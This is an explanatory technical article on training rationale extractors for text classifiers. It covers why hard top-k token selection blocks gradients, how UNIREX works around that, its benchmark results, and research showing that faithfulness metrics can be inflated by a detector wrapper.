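# Why hard top-k selection blocks gradient training of rationale extractors, and how systems work around it

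## Rationale extractors and why choosing the top k% of tokens gives them no gradient

A rationale is the part of an input text that accounts for a classifier's decision. When a classifier labels a film review as negative, for example, the rationale might be the two or three words that led to that label. A rationale extractor is a model that finds these words. It gives every token (a word or a piece of a word) an importance score, keeps the tokens with the highest scores and drops the rest. This is useful because the neural networks that do most text classification are opaque, and a person can check a short list of words against the text in a few seconds.

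Rationale extractors are hard to train because they either keep a token or drop it. A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much its error would change if each of its internal settings changed by a tiny amount. A tiny change in a token's score almost never alters which tokens are kept, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero, however bad the selection. Researchers have built several workarounds, but each has a drawback.

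### Scores, masks and the budget

*UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) gives a formulation that also fits most other systems. A task model takes an input of $n$ tokens and predicts a class. To explain that prediction, an extractor takes the same input and returns $n$ real numbers $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where a high $s_t$ marks token $t$ as a strong influence on the prediction.

To turn the scores into a rationale, the system converts them into a mask, a vector $m$ with one entry per token, 1 for kept and 0 for dropped. The usual rule is top-k% binarisation, which sets $m_t = 1$ if $s_t$ is among the highest k per cent of the scores and $m_t = 0$ otherwise. The number or share of tokens kept is called the budget. Chan and colleagues mention two other rules, keeping every token above a fixed score and keeping the highest-scoring run of consecutive tokens, but use top-k% because it is the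 most common in the explainability literature. The other two rules also either keep or drop each token outright, so switching to one of them would not restore the gradient.

An extractor can be a fixed algorithm or a trained model. Attribution algorithms score tokens by a fixed procedure, such as deleting each token in turn and recording how much the predicted probability changes, which takes about one run of the task model per token. Such a procedure has no parameters, so it needs no gradient, but it also can't be trained to do better. A learned extractor, typically a Transformer with a small output layer, scores all the tokens in one pass, and its developers can train it for whatever property they care about, provided that a gradient reaches it.

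There are two common ways to attach the extractor to the classifier. The classifier can read the whole input while the extractor explains the result, or, in a select-predict pipeline, the classifier (then called the predictor) can receive only the tokens that the extractor kept. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets for comparing rationale systems, treats pipeline rationales as inherently faithful, since it is known which snippets the predictor used. Chan and colleagues point out that hiding most of the input usually lowers accuracy, and that pipelines are hard to train end to end, meaning with one loss that adjusts the extractor and the predictor together. End-to-end training is hard because choosing the top k% of tokens gives the extractor no gradient.

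### Plausibility and faithfulness

People can dislike a rationale because it looks wrong to them, or because it looks fine but has little to do with what the classifier did. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to people. Researchers usually measure it as agreement with a gold rationale, the tokens that human annotators marked as the reason for the label. For CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, crowd workers highlighted the words in the question that justified the correct answer (*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, 2022). The rules were tighter for e-SNLI, whose items pair a premise with a hypothesis. According to DeYoung and colleagues, annotators had to mark at least one premise word if the premise entailed the hypothesis and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other, and they could mark only hypothesis words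 if neither held. So a gold rationale partly reflects the annotators' instructions. Annotators do agree with one another fairly well, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from about 0.62 on BoolQ and CoS-E to 0.85 on FEVER.

Faithfulness is how accurately the rationale reflects what the task model used for its prediction. This is harder to measure, because no annotator can look inside the network and mark the answer. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests that delete text and watch the classifier's confidence. Write $p_y(x)$ for the probability that the task model gives its predicted class $y$ on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the tokens in the rationale. Then

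$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_y(x) - p_y(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p_y(x) - p_y(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed from the input. A large drop suggests that the classifier relied on those tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept. If those tokens were enough for the prediction, the drop should be near zero, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

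Both formulas need a definite set of tokens, so when an extractor outputs scores, someone must choose how many tokens to keep. DeYoung and colleagues set this number for each dataset to the average length of the human rationales. They also compute an aggregate version, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so that the result does not depend on a single cut-off.

Their baseline results show that the more plausible of two methods can be the less faithful one. On film reviews they compared attention weights (the weights with which a network averages over its tokens) with LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered inputs. For agreement with the gold rationales, measured as the area under a precision-recall curve, attention scored 0.417, LIME 0.280 and random scores 0.259. For comprehensiveness, LIME scored 0.187, attention 0.129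 and random scores 0.058. LIME's choices matched the human rationales barely better than chance, yet they mattered more to the classifier than attention's did. This is one dataset, and on e-SNLI LIME led on both measures. The tests also have a weakness, because a review with half its words deleted is an odd text, and some of the classifier's lost confidence may come from that oddness. DeYoung and colleagues call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. Still, training for plausible rationales is not enough to ensure faithful ones.

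Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on the extractor only through $r$. The extractor's scores determine which tokens belong to $r$, but the scores themselves don't appear in the formulas. This is an obstacle to the obvious way of training the extractor, which is to turn the two measures into a loss (the number that training tries to reduce) and train on it directly.

### How backpropagation trains a network

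A neural network is a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as input, followed by a loss function that compares the final output with the right answer. To lower the loss, the training algorithm needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter, which it computes using the chain rule. Blondel and Roulet (2024) explain in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* that the derivative of a composite function is the product of the Jacobians of its steps. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each of a step's outputs with respect to each of its inputs. Backpropagation computes this product efficiently. It runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results, then starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the output and works backwards, multiplying by one Jacobian at a time. At each layer, this gives the derivatives for that layer's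 parameters and a vector to pass to the previous layer. After this backward pass, the optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the Jacobians are multiplied together, if one is all zeros, the derivative of the loss is zero for every parameter in the earlier steps.

### The factor that is zero

In an extractor with parameters $\phi$, the chain runs from the parameters to the scores, from the scores to the mask, and from the mask to the loss. The gradient is therefore

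$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}}_{\text{loss by mask}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}}_{\text{mask by scores}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{scores by parameters}}.$$

The outer factors can be computed as usual. The scores come out of a neural network, so backpropagation gives their derivatives with respect to its parameters. The loss also has a derivative with respect to the mask if the task model multiplies each token's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents it) by $m_t$. This multiplication also works for values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, so we can calculate how the loss would change if $m_t$ changed slightly.

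The trouble is in the middle. Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming*, write the selection of $K$ items as a small optimisation problem. Among all vectors of 0s and 1s with exactly $K$ ones, the mask is the one with the largest total score:

$$m(s) = \underset{m \in \{0,1\}^n}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t m_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t = K.$$

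(For top-k%, $K$ is k per cent of $n$, rounded.) They note that this function is piecewise constant and that its Jacobian is "either zero or undefined".

Let $a$ be the lowest score among the kept tokens and $b$ the highest among the dropped ones, and suppose that $a > b$. If every score changes by less than $(a - b)/2$, the kept tokens still score above the midpoint between $a$ and $b$ and the dropped tokens still score below it, so the mask does not change. The mask is therefore constant in a neighbourhood of $s$, and all $n \times n$ entries of $\partial m / \partial s$ are zero.

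If $a = b$, a tiny change to either score decides which token stays, so the mask jumps and has no derivative. *Fast LapSum* (2026), a paper on a smooth substitute for top-k, attributes the harm that hard selection does in training to this jump, because an arbitrarily small change in one score can change its mask value discontinuously. The jump occurs only when the tie is across the cut; two kept tokens can have equal scores without any effect. Exact ties between real-valued scores are so rare that the derivative is zero "almost everywhere" in the mathematical sense, and the software breaks any tie by a fixed rule. In practice, the optimiser almost always gets a zero derivative during training.

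The zero gradient also follows from the fact that the mask depends on the scores only through comparisons. In *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include among the properties of a proper top-k operator that adding the same constant to every score leaves the selection unchanged. A comparison is a step function, equal to 0 on one side of a threshold and 1 on the other. Blondel and Roulet note that the derivatives of comparison operators exist almost everywhere but carry no information and stop backpropagation. The same problem arises outside text, both in the recommendation system for which Zhu and colleagues select items and in *Shiva-DiT* (2026), which drops tokens inside a generative model to save computation.

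### "The plot is truly dull"

An invented example shows how information is lost. A classifier has to decide whether "the plot is truly dull" is positive or negative, and the right answer is negative. The extractor scores the five tokens 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, and can keep two. The mask keeps "plot" and "truly", a poor choice because neither word is negative. Given only those two words, the classifier has a loss of 1.2. If the extractor had kept "plot" and "dull", the loss would have been 0.2. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class, the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. If it gives "negative" a probability of 0.85 on the full sentence, sufficiency is 0.55 for the chosen rationale and would be 0.03 for "plot" and "dull".

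The simplest fix is to raise the score of "dull", which is currently 0.5. Until the score reaches 0.7, the top two tokens are still "plot" and "truly", and the loss stays at 1.2. Just past 0.7, "dull" overtakes "truly", the mask changes, and the loss drops by 1.0. Raising the score past 0.9, where "dull" also overtakes "plot", doesn't change the loss again because both words are already in the rationale. The loss is therefore constant on either side of 0.7, so its gradient at the current score of 0.5 is zero.

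The classifier still provides a useful signal. If we treat the mask entries as real numbers, we can differentiate the loss with respect to each of them. The derivatives might be 0, 0, 0, +0.2 and −0.6.

| Token | Score | Mask | Loss by mask entry | Loss by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| is | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| truly | 0.7 | 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
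| dull | 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

The −0.6 means that letting in a little of "dull" would lower the loss, and the +0.2 means that a little more of "truly" would raise it. Together, these values favor swapping the two words. They also roughly predict the gain. Taking "truly" from 1 to 0 should change the loss by −0.2, and taking "dull" from 0 to 1 should change it by −0.6, for a total of −0.8. The true change is −1.0; the prediction is off because the loss is not linear between mask entries of 0 and 1. Backpropagation computes this column of values, then multiplies it by a table of zeros. The extractor receives the result, shown in the last column of the table.

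### Zero is not the same as noisy

Neural networks train well even on inaccurate gradients, so why should the gradient from top-k selection prevent training? Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and the estimate can be far off in any one step. Training still works because the errors average out. Suppose the true derivative is −0.6 and single estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3. Any one estimate is almost worthless, and many have the wrong sign, but the mean of 10,000 estimates has a standard error of 0.03. The optimiser does much of this averaging automatically as it takes many small steps.

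More data does not help, because the extractor's gradient is zero for every sentence. Raising the learning rate or using an optimiser that rescales small gradients does not help either, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The zero gradient also cannot be used to detect the problem, since the gradient is zero when the loss has reached a minimum too. If no other loss trains the extractor, its scores will stay the same however long training runs.

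A finite difference can detect the change in loss that the gradient misses if the step is large enough, but the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of step, and every score needs its own extra run of the task model. The forward difference that Blondel and Roulet describe raises the score by $\delta$, runs the model again and divides the change in the loss by $\delta$. In the example, $\delta = 0.1$ gives 0. With $\delta = 0.25$, the score of "dull" passes the cutoff and the estimate is $-1.0 / 0.25 = -4$; with $\delta = 0.4$, it is $-2.5$. Doing this for every parameter of a network would take far too much computation, and Blondel and Roulet note that finite differences are seldom used in machine learning, where there can be millions or billions of dimensions.

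### What still gets a gradient

Hard top-k selection blocks the gradient to the extractor but not to the task model. The task model's parameters come after the mask in the chain, so the derivative of the loss with respect to them never passes through the selection, and they train normally on whatever tokens the extractor keeps. A falling loss can therefore mislead someone who trains both models together, because the classifier may be getting better at guessing the sentiment from "plot truly" while the extractor has not changed at all. Chan and colleagues report that, in their own system, the faithfulness loss cannot by default propagate back through the whole extractor, and they use it to adjust the task model.

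A loss on the scores themselves also gets through, because it involves no mask. Agreement with gold rationales is the standard case. Chan and colleagues treat it as a classification problem with one yes-or-no question per token, and suggest binary cross-entropy as the loss. In full, with $r^*_t = 1$ for the tokens that annotators marked and $q_t$ for the extractor's score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the logistic function, it reads

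$$L_{\text{plaus}} = -\sum_{t} \big[\, r^*_t \log q_t + (1 - r^*_t) \log (1 - q_t) \,\big], \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{plaus}}}{\partial s_t} = q_t - r^*_t.$$

Suppose that annotators marked "plot" and "dull". The derivatives for the five tokens are then about +0.52, −0.29, +0.57, +0.67 and −0.38, all nonzero. A gradient descent step applied directly to the scores, with a learning rate of 1, raises "dull" from 0.5 to 0.88 and lowers "truly" from 0.7 to 0.03, so the top two tokens are now the right ones. The system still uses hard selection to produce a rationale, but not in training.

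So with annotated rationales, an extractor can be trained for plausibility despite the missing gradient. But the film-review figures above are a reason not to assume that this training also makes its rationales faithful. Chan and colleagues add that annotators mark the words that justify the correct label, so when the classifier predicts a different label, the gold rationale explains a decision the classifier did not make.

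### Scores that select, and scores that also weight

Many systems use the scores twice, once to choose the tokens and once to scale them. The scaling lets gradients reach the scores of the chosen tokens, so the success of these systems doesn't show that top-k selection trains without special measures. Zhu and colleagues compare selection with and without scaling for the scores 4, 1, 3 and 2 with a budget of two. The plain mask is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, which doesn't preserve the size of the scores. The mask multiplied by the scores is $(4, 0, 3, 0)$, so a small change in either remaining score changes what the next part of the network receives.

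If token $t$ enters the task model with the weight $z_t = m_t s_t$, then away from ties the derivative of $z_t$ with respect to $s_t$ is $m_t$: 1 for a kept token and 0 for a dropped one. This derivative covers how much weight a kept token gets, but not the choice of which tokens to keep. Similarly, in the formulation by Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues, the mask that solves the optimisation problem has no useful derivative, but the value of the problem, which is the sum of the $K$ highest scores, does, and its gradient is the mask. For "the plot is truly dull" the sum is 1.6, and its gradient is $(0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$.

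Kept tokens therefore get a gradient and dropped tokens still get none. Suppose the loss has the same derivatives with respect to the weights as it had with respect to the mask entries, so 0, 0, 0, +0.2 and −0.6. The scores then receive 0, 0, 0, +0.2 and 0. The small gradient for "truly" gets through, but the much larger one for "dull" does not. Training now lowers the score of "truly". With a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant derivative, the score drops by 0.02 per step, and at the eleventh step it falls below 0.5 and "dull" replaces "truly". Training never raised the score of "dull", which was selected only because it had the next-highest score. If "is" had scored 0.55, the rationale would have become "plot is" instead.

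*Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a training loss computed over a language model's five most probable next tokens. Gradients flow through the values of those five, but the sixth token gets no gradient from this loss, however close it is to the fifth. The paper argues that this should do little harm, because the top five seldom change between training steps in a well-trained model and the fifth carries little probability. That argument is reasonable for this loss but transfers badly to extractors, because an extractor is not well trained at the start and its training has to change which tokens it selects.

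Weighting also makes the explanation less complete. The mask is no longer binary, so the classifier receives "plot" at 0.9 of its strength and "truly" at 0.7. Someone who reads the rationale sees the two words but not their weights, which another network computed from the entire sentence. A select-predict pipeline is attractive because the predictor receives only the selected words, and weighting weakens that property.

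### Bias and variance

Anyone who wants a strictly binary mask and a trained extractor has to put some substitute in the place of the useless derivative. A rule that supplies one is a gradient estimator, and two quantities describe how good it is. Write $g$ for the gradient that one would like to have and $\hat g$ for the estimate, which may vary randomly from one sample to the next. Then

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}[\hat g] - g, \qquad \text{variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g] \rVert^2\,\big].$$

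An estimator's bias is how far its estimates are from the true value on average, and collecting more samples doesn't change it. Its variance is how much the estimates scatter, and averaging over $N$ independent samples divides it by $N$.

These definitions leave open what $g$ should be. The true gradient of the loss through a hard top-k is zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would have no bias or variance but would be useless. Bias and variance become informative when $g$ is the gradient of a smoother loss, such as the average loss when the selection is partly random. In the running example, suppose we add to the score of "dull" a random number drawn uniformly from −0.3 to +0.3. The original score is 0.5, so the new score exceeds 0.7 one time in six. The average loss is 1.2 minus a sixth, or about 1.03, and it no longer jumps at 0.7. Each small increase in the original score makes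 the word slightly more likely to be selected, so the average loss has a slope of $-1.0/0.6$, or about −1.67.

The estimators differ widely in bias and variance when measured against that target. Differentiating each random run separately always gives zero, because each run still ends in a hard selection. This estimator has no variance, but its bias is as large as the gradient itself. A rule that always returns −1 also has no variance, and although its bias is 0.67, it has the correct sign. A rule that returns −10 one time in six and 0 otherwise is correct on average, but its standard deviation is about 3.7, so a single sample gives almost no information about the gradient. The constant −1 has the lower mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) when a training step averages fewer than about thirty samples. With more samples, the random rule has the lower error.

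## UNIREX: training the task model to follow the extractor

UNIREX keeps hard top-k% selection and uses no substitute for its missing derivative. Instead, Chan and colleagues train the task model, which does get a gradient, so that its predictions depend on the tokens the extractor picked. The extractor learns from human annotations. The method is easy to build, but the rationale and the classifier match largely because training changed the classifier.

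### The three losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of a task loss, a faithfulness loss in two parts, and a plausibility loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha_c L_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s L_{\text{suff}} + \alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}.$$

The task loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the full text. The plausibility loss compares the extractor's scores with the gold rationale, token by token. The two terms in the middle turn comprehensiveness and sufficiency into losses, with two changes. They use logarithms of probabilities, and they use the true class, because the predicted class can change from one training step to the next and would make an unstable target. If $p$ now stands for the probability of the true class and $\text{CE} = -\ln p$ for the cross-entropy, the basic forms are

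$$D_{\text{comp}} = \text{CE}(x) - \text{CE}(x \setminus r) = \ln \frac{p(x \setminus r)}{p(x)}, \qquad D_{\text{suff}} = \text{CE}(r) - \text{CE}(x) = \ln \frac{p(x)}{p(r)}.$$

$D_{\text{comp}}$ falls when the classifier becomes less sure of the true class without the rationale, and $D_{\text{suff}}$ falls when it becomes surer with the rationale alone. Neither has a lower limit. A classifier could push $p(x \setminus r)$ towards zero, and this one term would then swamp the rest of the loss. Chan and colleagues therefore add margins $m_c$ and $m_s$:

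$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max(-m_c,\, D_{\text{comp}}) + m_c, \qquad L_{\text{suff}} = \max(-m_s,\, D_{\text{suff}}) + m_s.$$

Once $D_{\text{comp}}$ reaches $-m_c$, the loss is zero and flat, so it gives the classifier no further gradient. With $m_c = 1$, for example, this happens when removing the rationale cuts the probability of the true class to $1/e$ (about 37 per cent) of its value on the full text.

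The system computes both losses at the five budgets used in ERASER's aggregate measures (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens) and averages the results, so each training sentence takes eleven runs of the classifier: one on the full text, five with a rationale removed and five with only a rationale kept.

The weights matter more than they seem to. Chan and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and found that 0.5 for both faithfulness terms usually worked best. With equal weights, and as long as neither margin has been reached, the full-text terms cancel:

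$$0.5\,D_{\text{comp}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{suff}} = 0.5\,\big[\text{CE}(r) - \text{CE}(x \setminus r)\big].$$

The faithfulness loss trains the classifier to predict the correct label from the rationale alone, and to be wrong, or at least unsure, when given only the rest of the text. Only the task loss uses the full original text.

### What the classifier learns from a bad rationale

In the invented example "the plot is truly dull", the extractor keeps "plot" and "truly". The classifier gives the correct class, negative, a probability of 0.85 on the full sentence, 0.30 on "plot truly", and 0.80 on the remainder, "the is dull". Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.05, which is too low, and sufficiency is 0.55, which is too high. With margins of 1 and 0.1, the comprehensiveness loss is $\ln(0.80/0.85) + 1 = 0.94$ and the sufficiency loss is $\ln(0.85/0.30) + 0.1 = 1.14$.

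Because the selection passes no gradient, training cannot make the obvious fix, which is to pick "dull". It can still change the classifier's parameters. Suppose that after some training the classifier gives 0.80 on "plot truly" and 0.35 on "the is dull". The losses fall to 0.11 and 0.16, comprehensiveness rises to 0.50 and sufficiency improves to 0.05. The rationale is still "plot truly", but the classifier now relies less on "dull", the one word that expresses an opinion.

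A classifier can follow the extractor on sufficiency only if the selected tokens carry information about the class. The sufficiency loss uses true labels, and over thousands of reviews "truly" appears as often in praise as in complaint, so no classifier can predict the label well from words like it. The comprehensiveness loss has no such limit, because a classifier can always lower its confidence.

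### Two backpropagation paths

Gradients from the faithfulness loss cannot pass back through top-k% selection to the extractor, so this loss updates the task model, as does the task loss. The plausibility loss updates the extractor. Chan and colleagues describe the extractor's rationales as indirectly optimised for faithfulness, through a task model regularised by adding the faithfulness loss to its training.

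The faithfulness loss's effect on the extractor depends on the architecture. In the Dual LM version, the task model and the extractor are separate Transformers with no shared parameters. The loss depends on the extractor only through the top-k mask, which passes no gradient, so the extractor learns only from gold rationales. If annotators marked "dull", the extractor learns to pick "dull" even if the classifier ignores that word.

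In the Shared LM version, both models use one encoder, the large part of the network that turns tokens into vectors. A small output layer on top predicts the class, and another one scores the tokens. For the encoder's parameters $\theta$, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{faith}}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{faith}}}{\partial \theta}\bigg|_{m\ \text{fixed}}}_{\text{through the classifier}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_{\text{faith}}}{\partial m} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial s} \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{through the selection}\; =\; 0}.$$

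The faithfulness loss therefore reaches the encoder, but only through the classifier. Each update treats the selected tokens as fixed and changes the encoder so that the predictions fit them better. The token scores also shift, since the scoring layer uses the same vectors, but the update doesn't steer them towards a better selection. Chan and colleagues call this a simple way to approximate end-to-end training, and the approximation consists of dropping the second term. Sharing the encoder may still help, as they argue, because using the classifier's vectors gives the scoring layer more information about how the classifier reaches its decision.

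UNIREX's results with larger scoring layers partly fit this account. Replacing the linear layer with networks of two and three hidden layers raised agreement with gold rationales (area under the precision-recall curve) from 0.826 to 0.838 and 0.845, respectively, but worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.144 and 0.154. Comprehensiveness rose and then fell, within the noise.

### When there are no gold rationales

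Without gold rationales, a separate extractor has no training signal. If the extractor shared the classifier's encoder, its scores would change as the encoder trained, but its scoring layer would remain untrained. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend a learned extractor only when at least a few gold rationales exist. Otherwise, UNIREX uses an attribution algorithm as the extractor and trains the classifier to fit that algorithm's output.

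On SST, a set of short film-review sentences with 6,920 training examples, the learned extractors still reached an agreement of about 0.75 when only 35 of the training sentences (0.5 per cent) had gold rationales. The system fills half of each batch of 32 from these 35 sentences, so each one appears about 200 times in one pass through the data.

For the fallback, Chan and colleagues use integrated gradients, an attribution algorithm that adds up the gradient of the predicted probability along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each step requires one backward pass. Fifty steps are standard but too slow inside a training loop, so they use three.

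### Results on SST

All the models are BigBird-Base, a Transformer that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Set-up | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Accuracy, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate models, no faithfulness loss | 0.142 ± 0.008 | 0.255 ± 0.007 | 94.86 ± 0.41 |
| Separate models, with faithfulness loss | 0.319 ± 0.090 | 0.167 ± 0.036 | 93.81 ± 0.54 |
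| Shared encoder, with faithfulness loss | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 93.68 ± 0.67 |
| Classifier trained towards random rationales | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 94.05 ± 0.35 |
| Classifier trained towards gold rationales | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 93.81 ± 0.54 |
| Classifier trained towards the unmarked tokens | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 93.47 ± 1.81 |
| Classifier trained towards 3-step integrated gradients | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 92.97 ± 0.44 |
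| Ordinary classifier, 3-step integrated gradients | 0.119 ± 0.009 | 0.258 ± 0.031 | 93.81 ± 0.55 |
| Ordinary classifier, 50-step integrated gradients | 0.265 ± 0.017 | 0.199 ± 0.040 | 93.81 ± 0.55 |

With separate models, adding the faithfulness loss raises comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and cuts sufficiency by a third, while accuracy falls by about one point. The gain almost certainly comes from the classifier adapting to the extractor, because the extractor trains on the plausibility loss alone in both runs, and its agreement with gold rationales hardly changes (0.844 to 0.858). Chan and colleagues chose the loss weights using a composite held-out score that includes faithfulness, so selection favored configurations whose extractor happened to suit the classifier. But choosing among a few weight settings is unlikely to explain such a large increase in comprehensiveness.

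The shared encoder does better on sufficiency and about equally well on comprehensiveness. The SST tables don't include a shared encoder trained without a faithfulness loss, so it's hard to say how much of this comes from sharing and how much from the loss.

Training towards random rationales confirms the asymmetry between the two losses. Sufficiency is poor, as expected if random words carry little information about the label. But comprehensiveness, at 0.171, is slightly higher than for a learned extractor without the faithfulness loss and much higher than for 3-step integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier. A classifier trained towards the unmarked tokens, which annotators did *not* consider reasons for the label, even scores as well on comprehensiveness as one trained towards the gold rationales. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness would conclude that the wrong words explain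 the classifier as well as the right ones, but sufficiency differs clearly, at 0.357 for the unmarked tokens and 0.249 for the gold rationales.

The last two rows of the table weaken the comparison with attribution algorithms. Three steps are a crude setting for integrated gradients, and with fifty steps the same algorithm on an unmodified classifier comes within the spread of UNIREX's separate models on both measures. UNIREX's clear advantages over the fifty-step version are speed and plausibility. That version takes about 112 times as long per sentence as the separate extractor, and its agreement with gold rationales is 0.577, against the extractor's 0.858.

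### Other datasets and human readers

On the four other datasets the effect of the faithfulness loss is uneven. Each cell gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Separate models, no faithfulness loss | Separate models, with it | Shared encoder, with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 0.024 / 0.238 | 0.283 / 0.216 | 0.313 / 0.213 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.180 / 0.390 | 0.293 / 0.321 | 0.390 / 0.424 |
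| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.127 / 0.322 | 0.135 / 0.165 | 0.198 / 0.171 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.311 / 0.371 | 0.335 / 0.346 | 0.353 / 0.356 |

Separate models improve greatly in comprehensiveness on Movies, although the spread there is ±0.217. On MultiRC, they improve in sufficiency but hardly at all in comprehensiveness, and on e-SNLI both gains are close to the noise. With a shared encoder, sufficiency on CoS-E is worse than without any faithfulness loss. Task performance with separate models falls by between 0.3 points (on e-SNLI) and 2.4 points (on MultiRC).

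Chan and colleagues combine their results into a composite score. They rescale each measure so that the worst method compared gets 0 and the best gets 1, then weight faithfulness, plausibility and task performance equally. Their best configuration beats the strongest baselines on this score by 32.9 per cent on average. However, faithfulness makes up only a third of the score. The version of UNIREX without a faithfulness loss beats every baseline on the composite, even though it has the worst faithfulness of all the methods that use gold rationales.

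In their conference slides, Chan and colleagues go further and call faithfulness and plausibility complementary objectives. The SST figures are compatible with that, but on MultiRC the more plausible rationales were much less faithful. A classifier trained towards integrated gradients scores 0.505 on comprehensiveness and −0.071 on sufficiency there, with rationales that hardly resemble the human ones (agreement of 0.188). The separate models have an agreement of 0.719 but score 0.135 on comprehensiveness and 0.165 on sufficiency.

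The paper also tests plausibility directly with a user study, in which five annotators saw 50 SST sentences with highlighted words and guessed the classifier's prediction. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time with rationales from UNIREX's separate models, 81.2 per cent with gold rationales and 41.2 per cent with rationales from A2R+P, a select-predict pipeline trained on gold rationales. For "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P selected much the same words as the gold rationale but predicted "positive". On a five-point scale for how well the rationale fits the prediction, UNIREX scored 3.96 and the gold rationales 4.00.

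These results support the claim that people find UNIREX's rationales convincing, with some reservations. Agreement among the annotators was low (Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level, was between 0.13 and 0.25). Without any highlighting, annotators named the true label 92 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent of those of a classifier with 94 per cent accuracy, they would have guessed its predictions about 87 per cent of the time by reading the sentence alone. The highlighted words do not seem to have improved on that rate. The study also provides no evidence about whether the classifier used those words.

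### Is a rationale faithful if the classifier was trained to fit it?

Training the task model to follow the extractor can, in one sense, make a rationale more faithful. Faithfulness is a relation between a rationale and a classifier, so changing either one can improve it. If the trained classifier's predictions really depend on the words the extractor picks, the rationale is a true account of that classifier, however it came to depend on them. The classifier may even be a better one, because it relies on words that people recognise as reasons, and the loss of about one point of accuracy is modest.

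But it is a different classifier from the one that ordinary training would have produced. Someone who wants to know why a model already in use rejected an application can't use UNIREX to find out, because the method would first replace the model. The rationale also can't reveal that a classifier relies on something unexpected. Suppose an ordinary classifier relies on the name of the director. An extractor trained on human annotations would never pick the name, and the faithfulness loss would train the classifier to rely on something else. If this only partly works, the classifier will still rely somewhat on the name, but the rationale won't show it. The developer can distinguish this from complete success only by using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and so needs to know what those measures prove after a classifier has trained on them.

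### Good scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a classifier can get near-perfect scores while its predictions and rationales stay the same. Their method exploits the fact that a rationale on its own, or the remainder of a text after its rationale is removed, looks different from a normal text. They trained a detector to distinguish full texts, rationales and remainders, and to identify the label each rationale or remainder belongs to, which gives five possible outputs for two classes. A wrapper then passes full texts to the original classifier, but returns a probability of 1 for the matching label when the input is a rationale and 0 when it is a remainder.

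On film reviews, with attention weights as the explanation, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. With randomly chosen tokens, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real explanation method scored without the wrapper. The F1 score on full texts stayed at 92.4. The detector classified 85 to 94 per cent of inputs correctly, so telling the three kinds of text apart is not hard for a language model.

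Subtracting one measure from the other exposes the weakness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{sufficiency} = p_y(r) - p_y(x \setminus r).$$

The probability on the full text cancels, so the two measures combined depend on the probabilities the classifier assigns to $y$ given the rationale alone and given the text with the rationale removed. The classifier's output on the full text matters only for determining which class $y$ is. This combined measure is nearly the quantity that UNIREX's faithfulness loss optimizes when its two weights are equal.

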